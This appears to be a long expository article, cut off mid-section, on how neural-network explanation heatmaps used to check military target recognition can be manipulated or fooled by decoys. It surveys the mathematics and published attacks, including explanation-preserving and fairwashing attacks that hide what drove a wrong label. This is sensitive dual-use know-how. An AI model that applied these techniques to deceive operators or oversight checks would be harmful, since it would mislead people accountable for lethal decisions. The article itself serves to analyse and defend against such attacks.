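# Adversarial manipulation of neural network explanations, and decoys that look correctly explained

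## How explanation maps work and how target recognition might rely on them

An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, is a picture that scores each part of a neural network's input by how much it contributed to the network's output. On a photograph of a tank, the map might colour the turret and tracks red and the surrounding field blue. The method that computes the map is called an explainer. Researchers have proposed explainers as a safeguard where a person must answer for a decision that software suggested, such as in automatic target recognition (ATR), the use of software to detect and classify military objects in sensor data.

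Adversarial manipulation of explanations means altering an input, a model or a system so that the explanation map misleads the people or programs that rely on it. Decoys raise a related problem without such tampering. A decoy is an object built to make an enemy mistake it for a real target, and a good one has the same visible features as the target. A network that recognises the target by those features will also identify the decoy as the target, and an accurate map will highlight those features on the decoy.

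### From image to map

Suppose a drone's camera takes a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels in which an air-defence vehicle stands beside a barn. The network receives 1,228,800 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. A convolutional network, a common kind for images, slides small filters across these numbers and produces grids called feature maps, whose values are high where a filter's pattern occurs. Early filters respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones, on coarser grids, respond to larger shapes. The last layer combines the results into one score per class. If the scores are 7.1 for air-defence vehicle, 4.9 for truck and 1.0 for car, the standard conversion into probabilities (exponentiate each score, then divide by the sum) gives about 90, 10 and 0.2 per cent.

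The explainer then takes the trained network, the image and one chosen class, and returns a number for each input value. Software merges these numbers across the three colour channels and overlays the result on the photograph. The map depends on the chosen class as well as the image, so explaining the score for another class, such as truck, will usually produce a different map from the same pixels.

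Explainers of this kind are post-hoc. They work on a finished model and explain one input at a time. Noppel and Wressnegger point out in *SoK* (2024), a systematization of attacks on explainers, that this makes them easy to attach to almost any network but also makes prediction and explanation separate computations. The two can therefore diverge, which an adversary can exploit.

### The main families of explainer

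The simplest explainers use the gradient, the rate at which the class score would change if one pixel changed slightly. If *f* is the class score and *xᵢ* the value of pixel *i*, the map shows the size of ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* at every pixel. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, describes the gradient's main weakness, which is saturation. Where the score has levelled off, a pixel can contribute a great deal to it and still have a gradient close to zero.

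Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heatmap, perhaps 20 by 20 cells for the drone image, which software stretches to full size. Averaging the gradients can produce a heatmap that does not reflect the prediction, so a later variant, HiResCAM, omits this step.

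Integrated gradients gets around saturation by starting from a reference image, the baseline, and adding up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the real image. With *x′ᵢ* for the baseline value of pixel *i*, its attribution is

IGᵢ = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*))/∂*xᵢ* dα

and the attributions of all the pixels add up exactly to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), the score of the image minus the score of the baseline. The first factor has an awkward consequence for aerial pictures. Many implementations use an all-black baseline, and a pixel whose value equals the baseline gets zero whatever its role. A completely black shadow then receives no credit, even if the network recognises the vehicle by its shadow.

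Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and distributes it backwards through the network. Each unit passes its share to the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed, and the total stays the same from layer to layer.

Perturbation methods need only the network's inputs and outputs. LIME divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour and brightness. It covers random selections of them with a neutral colour and records the class score for each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those scores and uses each patch's coefficient as its attribution. SHAP also measures what happens when features are absent, but it assigns attributions using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is added,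 taken over every possible order of adding the features. The exact calculation takes 2ᵈ evaluations for *d* features, or more than a million for 20 patches, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

These recipes often give different answers. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Explanations can also disagree without any method having failed. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, *f* = *x₁x₂*, at the point where both equal 1. Here *x₁* could stand for "launch tubes visible" and *x₂* for "tracks visible". Integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature half the credit. With the baseline (1, 0), where the tubes are already there, all the credit goes to the tracks. Each answer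 is correct for the comparison its baseline sets up. An operator looking at one heatmap therefore sees the result of one set of such choices, and Sarpong and Commey argue that anyone who reports a heatmap should report those choices with it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually drove the model's output, and plausible if it looks right to the person or program checking it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing, defines the terms similarly and warns against confusing them. It says that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when faithfulness has legal consequences.

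Faithfulness and plausibility do not guarantee each other, and neither makes the prediction correct. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes plausibility as how convincing an explanation is, regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful. People judge plausibility by how well the explanation fits the steps they already believe are proper. An operator who knows that launch tubes distinguish an air-defence vehicle will be satisfied when the map highlights the tubes in red.

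Maps can satisfy people in this way even when they have very little connection to the model. The best-known case is guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method. Sarpong and Commey recount that when Adebayo and colleagues replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, guided backpropagation still produced visually similar maps. These maps, which no adversary had manipulated, followed the outlines of the objects and depended only weakly on what the network had learned.

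Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Researchers have no independent record of the "true" attribution to compare a map with, so they use indirect tests, such as deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how fast the class score falls. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) demonstrates that existing criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Which explanation counts as more faithful therefore depends partly on the criterion, and a certificate of faithfulness for a weapon system's explainer would hold only relative to the criterion used.

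### Two forms of explanation check

An explanation check means accepting or rejecting a model's output based on whether its attribution map looks plausible. In the first form, an operator sees the detection and the map side by side and confirms the detection if the map highlights the parts that should identify such a target.

In the second form, a program checks the map. Engineers store reference maps for each class, or a rule such as "most of the attribution must lie on the object". For every new detection, the program measures how far its map is from the expected one, or counts how many top-ranked pixels the two share, and raises an alarm when the match is poor. Some published defences use maps in a related way. Noppel and Wressnegger describe one, Februus, which uses Grad-CAM to locate a backdoor trigger. A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model's weights that appears only when the input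 contains a chosen pattern, the trigger.

Both forms rely on the sound idea that an explanation map can expose an adversarial example, which is an input someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. One way to make such an input is to add a small patch to the scene. If the attacker does not account for the map, the patch will contribute heavily to the wrong prediction and the map will highlight it, revealing the attack. Noppel and Wressnegger note that an attacker who does account for the map can get past Februus.

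### What military developers have proposed

The clearest example of how an operator might check detections comes from the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European project to replace aircraft such as the Eurofighter from 2040. *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) presents a web-based simulation in which the user operates a drone flying ahead of the main force to find hostile air-defence systems. Military vehicles stand among civilian buildings and traffic. For each detection, the user sees a LIME heatmap of the features essential to it, then confirms the detection, rejects it or marks it for investigation. The stated aim of the heatmap is to keep an operator "with meaningful control in the loop". The developers built the demonstrator to provoke discussion about ethics, using synthetic video from an Airbus pilot-training environment. The software records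 users' reactions, but the paper doesn't report whether the heatmaps helped anyone catch an error.

A more recent design limits the computation spent on maps during live surveillance. Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI*, combine YOLOv8, a fast object detector, with SHAP in a system called Digital Shield. They trained and tested it on a public set of 26,315 drone and satellite images in 12 classes. Detection runs continuously at 35 frames per second on a workstation graphics card, but the system computes a SHAP map only when the predicted class is on a high-priority list (tanks, artillery, aircraft, weapons), the confidence falls in an uncertain band such as 0.4 to 0.6, or the operator asks for one.

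Al-Omari and colleagues expect the maps to expose false alarms, including those caused by deliberate camouflage. An operator who sees that an alert depends on shadows or background could downgrade it. They have not yet supported this argument with an operator study, and they leave adversarial robustness to future work. An enemy could also exploit a gap in the triggers. If camouflage leads the detector to label a tank "civilian vehicle" with a confidence of 0.9, neither automatic trigger fires, and no map appears unless the operator already has a reason to ask for one.

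Radar imagery best illustrates what developers hope an operator will notice. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes collected along the sensor's path, and untrained people find these images hard to read. *PAHD* (2024), by Wijeratne, Zhang and three colleagues, presents a SAR classifier; two of the five work at the US Army Research Laboratory. The classifier treats each pixel as a node in a graph, linked to its eight neighbours, and shows a commanding officer the most probable classes and the pixels that most influenced the result. It reached 99.2 per cent accuracy on MSTAR, a standard collection of radar images of ten types of ground vehicle. Correct classifications relied mainly on the vehicle and its radar shadow, while wrong ones often relied on background.

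An officer could use that pattern as a warning if it were dependable. The publication illustrates it with three images, two of them errors, and doesn't count how often a scattered map accompanies a mistake or a correct answer. In both errors, the probabilities were already a warning because the true class was close behind the network's answer. The network labelled a BTR-70 personnel carrier as a BMP-2 at 46 per cent, with the true class at 39, and a T-72 tank as a BRDM-2 scout car at 27 per cent, with the true class at 25. It is therefore hard to tell how much the map added. The images also came from a benchmark, where nobody was trying to deceive the network.

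Researchers at Raytheon built a prototype for overhead images of aircraft. In *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues write that operators need an explanation of each detection to verify that the target is correct. They wanted to use Grad-CAM, which requires access to a network's internals, but the recogniser might be a vendor's closed product. So they trained a second network on labelled satellite images to count an aircraft's engines, and applied Grad-CAM to that network instead. Some maps highlighted the wings, tail and engines, as an analyst would hope. Others were nearly blank, highlighted the edge of the picture, or marked a single wing. A substitute network can also give the same answers as the original for different reasons, in which case even a perfectly faithful map of the substitute doesn't show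 why the original system made the detection.

None of the four publications reports a fielded system or measures whether operators chose targets more accurately with maps than without them. They do show that the explanation check is a serious proposal, since buttons and trigger rules have already been designed around it.

### Where an adversary can intervene

Noppel and Wressnegger sort attacks by what the adversary can reach, starting with the input. The attacker may change every pixel too slightly for people to notice, or change a limited region as much as necessary, as with a patch. Of the 31 works in their overview table, 16 alter only the input. On a battlefield, the enemy can usually alter only the scene in front of the sensor, using paint, nets, reflectors and decoys, and cannot edit data inside the drone's computer. A high success rate for an attack that needs exact control of every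 pixel is therefore weaker evidence about combat than it seems.

The second point is the model. An attacker who can alter the weights may install a backdoor or change the maps for every input, but the altered model has to pass acceptance tests. Noppel and Wressnegger express this as a limit on side effects: accuracy on test data may fall by no more than a small amount ε, or the altered model must give the same label as the original on all but a fraction ε of inputs. A military buyer faces this threat when it downloads the model or has an outside service train it.

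An attacker is in the strongest position when they control the whole system. They can then take the prediction from one model and the explanation from another, for instance to make a biased model appear fair. The Raytheon prototype has the same structure, since it also explains a second network in place of the first, but its purpose was honest and the arrangement was openly described.

Adversaries differ in what they know about the model as well as in what they can reach. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, such as its weights, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Explainers are classified in the same way. Gradients, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LRP are white-box methods, while LIME and SHAP need only inputs and outputs, which is why the FCAS developers chose LIME for a proprietary Airbus recogniser. An enemy without access to a fielded recogniser would have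 to build the attack against a similar model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works against the real one.

An explanation-aware attack is designed to control the attribution map, either alone or together with the prediction. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish three kinds. An explanation-preserving attack changes the prediction but keeps the original map, so a vehicle gets a different label while the red patch stays where it was. A prediction-preserving attack keeps the label but corrupts the map, which could lead an operator to reject a genuine target. A dual attack changes both, and the attacker may choose a new map that fits the false label.

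### Plausible maps beside wrong predictions

An operator who checks an explanation map can see whether it looks plausible, and has to infer from this whether the prediction is right. This inference fails when a wrong prediction comes with a plausible map, which an enemy can bring about in two ways. The first is to manipulate the explanation so that the map hides what really produced the wrong label. A more robust explainer might help in this case. The second is to build a convincing decoy. The explainer then works properly and marks the tubes and tracks that the network used, but these are made of plywood. A more faithful explainer would only confirm the mistake, so the operator needs a different kind of information, either from another sensor or from watching what the object does over time.

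| | Map looks plausible | Map looks implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction is right** | The operator accepts a real target. | The operator may reject a real target. The cause may be a poor explainer, a network that relies on background, or a prediction-preserving attack. |
| **Prediction is wrong** | The operator accepts an error. The cause may be a manipulated explanation, or a convincing decoy with a faithful map. | The operator has a chance to catch the error, as with radar maps scattered over the background. |

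## Mathematical reasons explanations can be manipulated

A small change to an input can alter a network's attribution map substantially while barely moving its score, even though both come from the same weights. The score is a single number, and a gradient map shows how sensitive that number is to each pixel. A function's slopes can change completely while its value stays almost the same, much as a corrugated track is almost level although its slope changes every few centimetres.

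### Curvature

Take a model with two input features and the score

*f*(*x₁*, *x₂*) = *x₁* + 0.01 sin(1000 *x₂*).

The sine term never adds or subtracts more than 0.01, but its slope, 10 cos(1000 *x₂*), can be as large as 10. At *x₂* = 0 the gradient is (1, 10), so the map gives the second feature ten times the importance of the first. Raising *x₂* to π/2000, or about 0.00157, increases the score by 0.01 and reduces the cosine to zero. The gradient becomes (1, 0), and the second feature disappears from the map. An attacker can keep the score exactly the same by also lowering *x₁* by 0.01, which doesn't affect the gradient.

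This works because the ripple is low but very frequent. Its steepest slope is its height times its frequency, 0.01 × 1000 = 10. The slope changes at a rate of up to the height times the frequency squared, 0.01 × 1000² = 10,000. The ripple can therefore determine the map even when it is too low to affect a decision.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turned this idea into a bound. Their theorem concerns networks built from softplus units. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, the standard unit that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Its formula is (1/β) log(1 + e^(β*z*)), and a larger β gives a sharper bend near zero. Let *p* and *p₀* be two inputs with the same score, and let *h* be the gradient rescaled to length 1, which keeps the relative importance of the pixels. Then

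‖*h*(*p*) − *h*(*p₀*)‖ ≤ |λₘₐₓ| · *d*(*p*, *p₀*) ≤ β*C* · *d*(*p*, *p₀*).

All inputs with the same score form a surface. The distance *d* is the length of the shortest path from *p* to *p₀* along that surface, λₘₐₓ is the surface's greatest curvature in the neighbourhood, and *C* is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The map can change by at most λₘₐₓ times *d*. The theorem also assumes that the surface is in one piece near *p* and that the length of the unscaled gradient there is at least some positive number *c*.

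The proof first shows that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has size at most β times a constant computed from the weights. The curvature of the surface equals the Hessian, restricted to directions along the surface, divided by the length of the gradient. Because of this division, the proof needs the minimum *c*. Where the gradient is nearly zero, a small absolute change can turn it in a completely different direction. Curvature limits how fast the gradient's direction can turn at each point, and adding up these limits along the route gives the bound.

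The first inequality holds for any smooth score, including the ripple. Along the constant-score route from (0, 0) to (−0.01, 0.00157), the sharpest curvature is 10,000 and the length is about 0.0102, so the bound is about 102. The rescaled gradient actually changes by 1.34. Two arrows of length 1 can never differ by more than 2, so a bound of 102 doesn't rule out any change. A large bound also doesn't prove that an attack exists. The evidence that attacks exist comes from experiments in which Dombrowski and colleagues altered photographs to produce maps of their choice.

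They also point out that two inputs can be close together in a straight line and far apart along the surface. This is true of the ripple too. If *x₂* rises to 0.00314, the score returns to its starting value and the gradient becomes (1, −10). The straight-line distance is 0.0031, but the route along the surface is about 0.0204, more than six times as long. An image that looks almost identical to the original can therefore have a very different map, because the theorem depends on the distance along the surface, which can be large.

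In a follow-up, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) derived a simpler bound that doesn't require a constant score. The change in the ordinary gradient is at most the largest size of the Hessian times the length of any path between the two inputs. For the step from *x₂* = 0 to 0.00157, the bound is 10,000 × 0.00157 = 15.7, reasonably close to the true change of 10. A network's Hessian depends on the size of its weights and on how sharply its activation functions curve (for softplus, the second derivative is at most β/4). Smaller weights and gentler curves therefore lower the upper limit on how much the gradient can be manipulated, which is the reasoning behind several smoothing defences.

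#### Networks with ReLU units

The softplus bound gives no finite limit for the many image networks that use ReLU, because softplus becomes ReLU as β goes to infinity, and the bound grows with β. A ReLU network's score is made of linear pieces, so its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the kinks where pieces meet.

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two units,

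*g* = relu((*x₁* + *x₂*)/√2) + relu((*x₁* − *x₂*)/√2).

The inputs with a score of exactly 1 form a line with two corners. The gradient is (0.71, −0.71) before the first corner, (1.41, 0) between the corners, and (0.71, 0.71) after the second. The second feature's contribution switches from negative to positive along the line, even though the score stays the same.

They also bound the change in the gradient of a fully connected ReLU network along paths on which the score stays constant. The squared change is at most the number of kinks crossed times the product of the layers' squared weight norms. For the small network, this bound is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, while the true squared change is 2. The bound is less useful for large networks. The gradient's length is at most the product of the weight norms, so two gradients can differ by at most twice that product, however many kinks lie between them. Once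 a path crosses four kinks, the bound is no tighter than this simpler limit, and a path in a network with millions of units may cross far more.

The weights of a fixed ReLU network limit how much its gradient map can change, though the limit may be much too high to help an operator. This limit also qualifies Sarpong and Commey's statement that a small perturbation can change the map of a ReLU network by an amount that "can be made arbitrarily large".

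Kinks do make it harder in practice to steer the map towards a chosen picture. The attacker needs to know how the map changes with each pixel, and on a flat piece it doesn't change. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues got around this by replacing ReLU with softplus while they searched for the altered image, then testing the result on the original network. The flat pieces therefore offer little protection, because the attacker needs only a smooth copy of the model to work on.

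#### Integrated gradients and newer networks

The ripple barely affects integrated gradients. With the baseline (0, 0), the attribution of *x₂* is 0.01 sin(1000 *x₂*), which never exceeds 0.01, because the upward and downward slopes cancel along the path. But this result depends on the score being a sum of separate terms, one for each feature. In an image network, pixels interact, so changing one can alter the attribution of many others. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues manipulated integrated-gradients maps too.

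*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) compares plain gradient maps with integrated gradients in a single-layer model. How far a plain gradient map can move depends on the curvature of the activation function and the size of the weights. Integrated gradients average along a path, but the limit on their movement still depends on that curvature, as well as on the activation's slope and the distance from the baseline to the image. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) also uses a curvature argument, bounding the worst-case change with the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue. It includes experiments on vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, but leaves a fuller theory of them to future work.

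### Directions that real images never take

Curvature helps an attacker who alters the input. An attacker who can alter the model has an additional freedom, since training and testing only examine the model's behaviour on realistic data. Suppose that every real image has *x₂* = 0. The models

*f* = *x₁* and *f̃* = *x₁* + 50 *x₂*

then give the same score on every real image, and no test on real images can distinguish them. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 50). On the same image with the same score, one map highlights the first feature and the other highlights almost nothing except the second.

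In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved a general version. They assume that the data lie on a smooth *d*-dimensional surface inside a *D*-dimensional space, where *D* is the number of input values and *d* is much smaller than *D*. This is plausible for images, because random pixel values almost never produce a photograph of anything. Their theorem covers any classifier *g* with bounded derivatives and any choice of target map for each input. It guarantees that there is another classifier that equals *g* everywhere on the data surface and whose map differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most *d*/*D*. The error is measured after rescaling both maps to values between −0.5 and 0.5.

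The proof separates the directions that run along the data surface from those that leave it. In the *d* directions along the surface, the slopes of the two classifiers must agree, since the classifiers give the same score at neighbouring data points. In the other *D* − *d* directions, the data don't constrain the slopes. Anders and colleagues show that the classifier can always be extended smoothly beyond the surface with any chosen slopes, so these directions can match the target exactly. Each of the *d* directions along the surface contributes a squared error of at most 1, so the mean squared error over all *D* directions is at most *d*/*D*.

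Anders and colleagues used 30 dimensions to approximate the data around each image in two datasets of 28 by 28 pixel images. With *d* = 30 and *D* = 784, the bound is 0.038, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2 on a scale of width 1. The attacker can therefore control most of the map. The choice of target also matters, because the attacker cannot reproduce the part of a target map that lies along the data surface.

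Redundant inputs make the attack especially simple. In an example from Anders and colleagues, a bank scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, which a gradient map would reveal. The bank then adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds 1000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score. The extra term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for tax, so gender accounts for less than 0.1% of the total magnitude.

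A target recogniser could contain the same kind of redundancy. Suppose it takes pictures from a thermal camera and stores each one as three identical colour channels, because standard image networks expect three. For each pixel *i*, a supplier could add the term λᵢ × (redᵢ − greenᵢ) to the score. The term is zero in every picture, but it adds λᵢ to the gradient in the red channel and −λᵢ in the green. If the explanation software merges the channels by adding the absolute values of their gradients, the supplier can choose large enough values of λᵢ to make the explanation show any image, including a neat outline of launch tubes.

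The proof covers the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, but not integrated gradients for general networks. The example with 50 *x₂* shows why multiplying by the input needs separate treatment. Since *x₂* is always zero, its gradient times its value is also zero, and the manipulation disappears from the map. If *x₂* were 1 in every image instead, the model *x₁* + 50(*x₂* − 1) would restore the manipulation by giving *x₂* an attribution of 50. The proof relies on a shift of this kind.

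The two models also agree exactly only on images that lie on the data surface, and sensor noise pushes images off it. If noise raises *x₂* to 0.01, the altered model's score changes by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, while the original's does not change. A buyer could test for this by adding small random changes to test images, but an attacker could prepare for that test by combining the two ideas. The model *x₁* + 0.01 sin(5000 *x₂*) has the same gradient, (1, 50), on the real images, and its score never differs from *x₁* by more than 0.01. Noise would then hardly affect the score, but it would make the map unstable, so the buyer would have to compare maps as well as scores.

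The theorem proves that a manipulated classifier exists but doesn't give a practical way to build one. When the data lie on a flat surface, Anders and colleagues can write this classifier down explicitly, as in the loan example. For ordinary networks and curved data, they had to approximate it by retraining, and its agreement with the original was close but not exact.

### A limit on the attacker

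*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) studied attacks that try to change a network's prediction while keeping its explanation map the same. It showed that these two goals conflict when the map is made with integrated gradients, which seems to favour the defender.

Let *x* be the benign image, *x\** the altered one and *f* the score. Zhang and colleagues use the benign image as the baseline for the altered one, so that the attribution Δ*mᵢ* of pixel *i* measures its part in the change of score. As with any baseline, these attributions add up to the difference in score, *f*(*x\**) − *f*(*x*). A sum of numbers can't exceed the sum of their absolute values, and therefore

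*f*(*x\**) − *f*(*x*) = Σ Δ*mᵢ* ≤ Σ |Δ*mᵢ*|.

For instance, if three pixels contribute 3, 4 and −2, the score rises by 5 and the total absolute change is 9. When no contribution is negative, the two totals are equal. The proof assumes only that *f* is smooth enough for the integral to give the exact difference.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a confident misclassification needs a large difference between the maps, but this depends on what counts as large. Suppose the attack must raise the score by 5 and the image has 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total). If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each pixel's attribution changes by 5/50,176, or about 0.0001. In a map where 1,000 pixels on the vehicle have attributions of 0.01 each, this would change each of those pixels by one per cent, which no operator would see. The inequality restricts only the total change, so the attacker can choose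 how to distribute it. Zhang and colleagues define *f* as a probability, which can rise by at most 1, so the average change per pixel would be at most about 0.00002.

They acknowledge that the constraint may be loose. An attack succeeds if it raises the score past one threshold while keeping the change in the map below another, and the inequality rules this out only when the first threshold is higher than the second. A program that adds up absolute changes over the whole picture could in principle detect a total of 5, but in practice its detection threshold would have to be higher than the differences between ordinary images of the same vehicle.

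The inequality also doesn't directly describe the maps an operator sees, because it uses the benign image as a baseline, while the displayed maps would normally share a baseline such as a black image. Zhang and colleagues adopted their version because they found the difference between the displayed maps hard to quantify. If two maps share a baseline and explain the same score, the same limit follows directly, because their totals differ by exactly the change in score. However, software usually explains whichever class the network has predicted, so the operator would see a map for "air-defence vehicle" on the benign image and a map for "truck" on the altered one. If each of these two scores is, say, 7 above its baseline, both maps add up to 7, and the inequality doesn't force them to differ.

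Explanations can be manipulated because fixing the prediction and the total puts only a few conditions on a map with 50,176 values, which leaves many maps possible. Zhang and colleagues speculate about a related cause: each explainer captures only one aspect of the network's behaviour, such as its gradients or its response to masking, so the attacker has to imitate normal behaviour only in that aspect.

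### Attack cost and real sensors

None of these results shows how much effort an attack takes. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues needed between 500 and 1,500 rounds of adjustment per image on their main network and 4,000 on another. For integrated gradients, each of the 500 rounds used 30 points along the path, or about 15,000 gradient calculations per image. That is practical on a computer, but the attack also required full knowledge of the network, and it produced an image file rather than a physical object in a field.

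Rounding in a camera is by itself a weak defence against the ripple attack if the attacker plans for it. Ordinary cameras store brightness in 256 levels, which are 0.0039 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.00157 is less than half a step, so rounding removes it. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can raise *x₂* by exactly two steps, to 0.00784. This takes the ripple through one and a quarter cycles, and the gradient is (1, 0.11), almost the same as before.

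Random noise is harder to plan for. In the ripple example, an error of one brightness step changes the second component of the gradient from 10 to −7, so the attacker can no longer predict the map and the operator can't rely on it. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues observed this sensitivity without any attacker, in a ReLU network trained on small photographs. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent of the input range reduced the correlation between the original and new maps to 0.73, and noise of 2.5 per cent reduced it to 0.32. The high curvature that can make a map easy to manipulate on a computer can also make it hard to control through a real sensor.

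To control the explanation map in the field, an enemy would need a physical change that works across a range of distances, angles and lighting. Radar restricts the enemy further, because a reflector on the ground affects a group of pixels together in a synthetic aperture radar image, and the enemy can't set them one by one. The bounds apply to any pair of inputs and don't show which inputs paint, nets or reflectors can produce. A manipulated model can produce a false map for an unaltered scene, but the attacker must get access to the weights before the system enters service.

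## Experiments that alter the input image

Researchers have altered input images to attack explanations with two aims. Prediction-preserving attacks change the attribution map but keep the label. Other attacks produce a false label and also control the map. Of these, explanation-preserving attacks keep the map as it was for the unaltered image, and dual attacks move it to a place the attacker chooses.

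In nearly all these experiments, researchers change an image file's pixel values by small amounts and feed the altered file straight into the network and the explainer. This tests whether a deceptive image exists close to the original and whether a computer can find it, but not whether paint or camouflage nets could produce the same image in front of a camera. The success rates therefore apply to an attacker who can edit the file, perhaps by breaking into the link between a drone's camera and its recogniser. Printed patches are a harder test because a camera has to photograph them.

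These experiments usually use images from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 mostly everyday classes. The networks only have to classify each photograph, which is easier than finding a small vehicle in a wide aerial view.

### The same label with a different map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) introduced the prediction-preserving attack in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They searched for the altered image whose explanation map differed most from the original map, while keeping the predicted class the same and changing no pixel value by more than a limit ε. In their printed examples, ε is 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The search took 300 small steps, and each step moved every pixel value up or down, whichever increased the difference between the maps. The program then kept the image with the most different map among those that still had the original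 label.

The attack had three versions, each with its own definition of a "different" map. The first lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest. The second moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible across the picture. The third, the targeted version, raised the scores inside a region the researchers had picked.

The main experiment used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, the compact network SqueezeNet, and three explainers: the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT is related to layer-wise relevance propagation and compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image. The attack changed no labels and barely affected the network's confidence. Its first two versions disturbed the maps far more than random changes of the same size did. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three explainers to manipulate.

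The targeted version matters most for an explanation check but has the least evidence. In the best example, the network correctly labels a photograph of a trailer truck before and after the attack, while the maps from all three explainers shift to a cloud above the truck. Ghorbani and colleagues give no average for this version because each photograph needs its own target region, so the evidence is limited to a handful of pictures.

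As a control, they raised or lowered every pixel by 8 at random. For every explainer, the old and new maps then shared on average fewer than 30 per cent of their 1,000 highest-ranked pixels. A program that checks maps by counting shared top pixels could therefore raise an alarm when nobody has attacked the image. Yet the random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps, so a person might see no change where the program reported one. The movement of the map's centre of mass agreed better with what viewers noticed than the pixel counts did.

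The researchers also used 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller photographs, to compare the direction of change that alters the map fastest with the one that alters the prediction score fastest. The two directions can be at right angles, which helps to explain how an attacker can change the map without changing the label. The CIFAR-10 maps were more robust than the ImageNet ones, which fits the researchers' argument that fragility grows with the number of input values.

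This attack also works on influence functions, which explain a prediction by finding the training images that contributed most to it. Ghorbani and colleagues altered 200 test photographs of roses and sunflowers, and on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. In one case the network's confidence in the label "sunflower" rose, but the training images offered as the explanation changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses. Showing an operator similar vehicles from the training set instead of a heatmap would therefore not remove the problem by itself.

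Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient map of the altered image correctly measures the network's sensitivity at that image. The new map is faithful to the gradient but implausible, and a more accurate explainer would not restore the old map.

Dombrowski and colleagues, in the 2019 paper that contains the softplus bound, made the attack more demanding. They wanted the altered image to produce one particular map. For every attempt they drew two random photographs from ImageNet, computed the map of one and used it as the target for the other. Their program then reduced the sum

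‖*h*(*x*) − *hₜ*‖² + γ‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x₀*)‖²,

where *x₀* is the original image, *x* the altered one, *h*(*x*) its map, *hₜ* the target map and *g* the network's output. The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second holds the output in place, and γ sets the balance between them.

The experiments covered 100 images for each of six explainers, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. The predicted class never changed. The median difference in the network's outputs was about 0.001, so a monitor that watched the network's confidence would have had almost nothing to detect. By three measures of similarity, the new maps closely resembled their targets and the altered photographs closely resembled the originals. In one example, a picture of a dog has the map of a cat. In another, the map spells out a sentence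 saying that the explanation was manipulated. The main network was VGG-16, and the attack on gradient maps gave comparable results on three other networks.

### A wrong label with the original map

An explanation-preserving attack seems harder, because the network's reasons ought to change when its answer does. Zhang and colleagues, whose inequality for integrated gradients appeared in the previous section, built such an attack and named it ADV². It searches for an image *x* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

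ℓₚ(*f*(*x*), *cₜ*) + λ ℓₘ(*g*(*x*), *mₜ*), subject to |*xᵢ* − *x₀ᵢ*| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*.

Here *f* is the network, *cₜ* the false class the attacker wants, *g* the explainer and *mₜ* the map the attacker wants, which in the main experiment is the map of the unaltered image *x₀*. The prediction loss ℓₚ is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the false class. It is 4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. The map loss ℓₘ is the sum of the squared differences between the current map and the wanted one. The weight λ sets how much the map loss counts. It was 0.007 against gradient maps, so squared differences totalling 100 would add 0.7 to the total loss.

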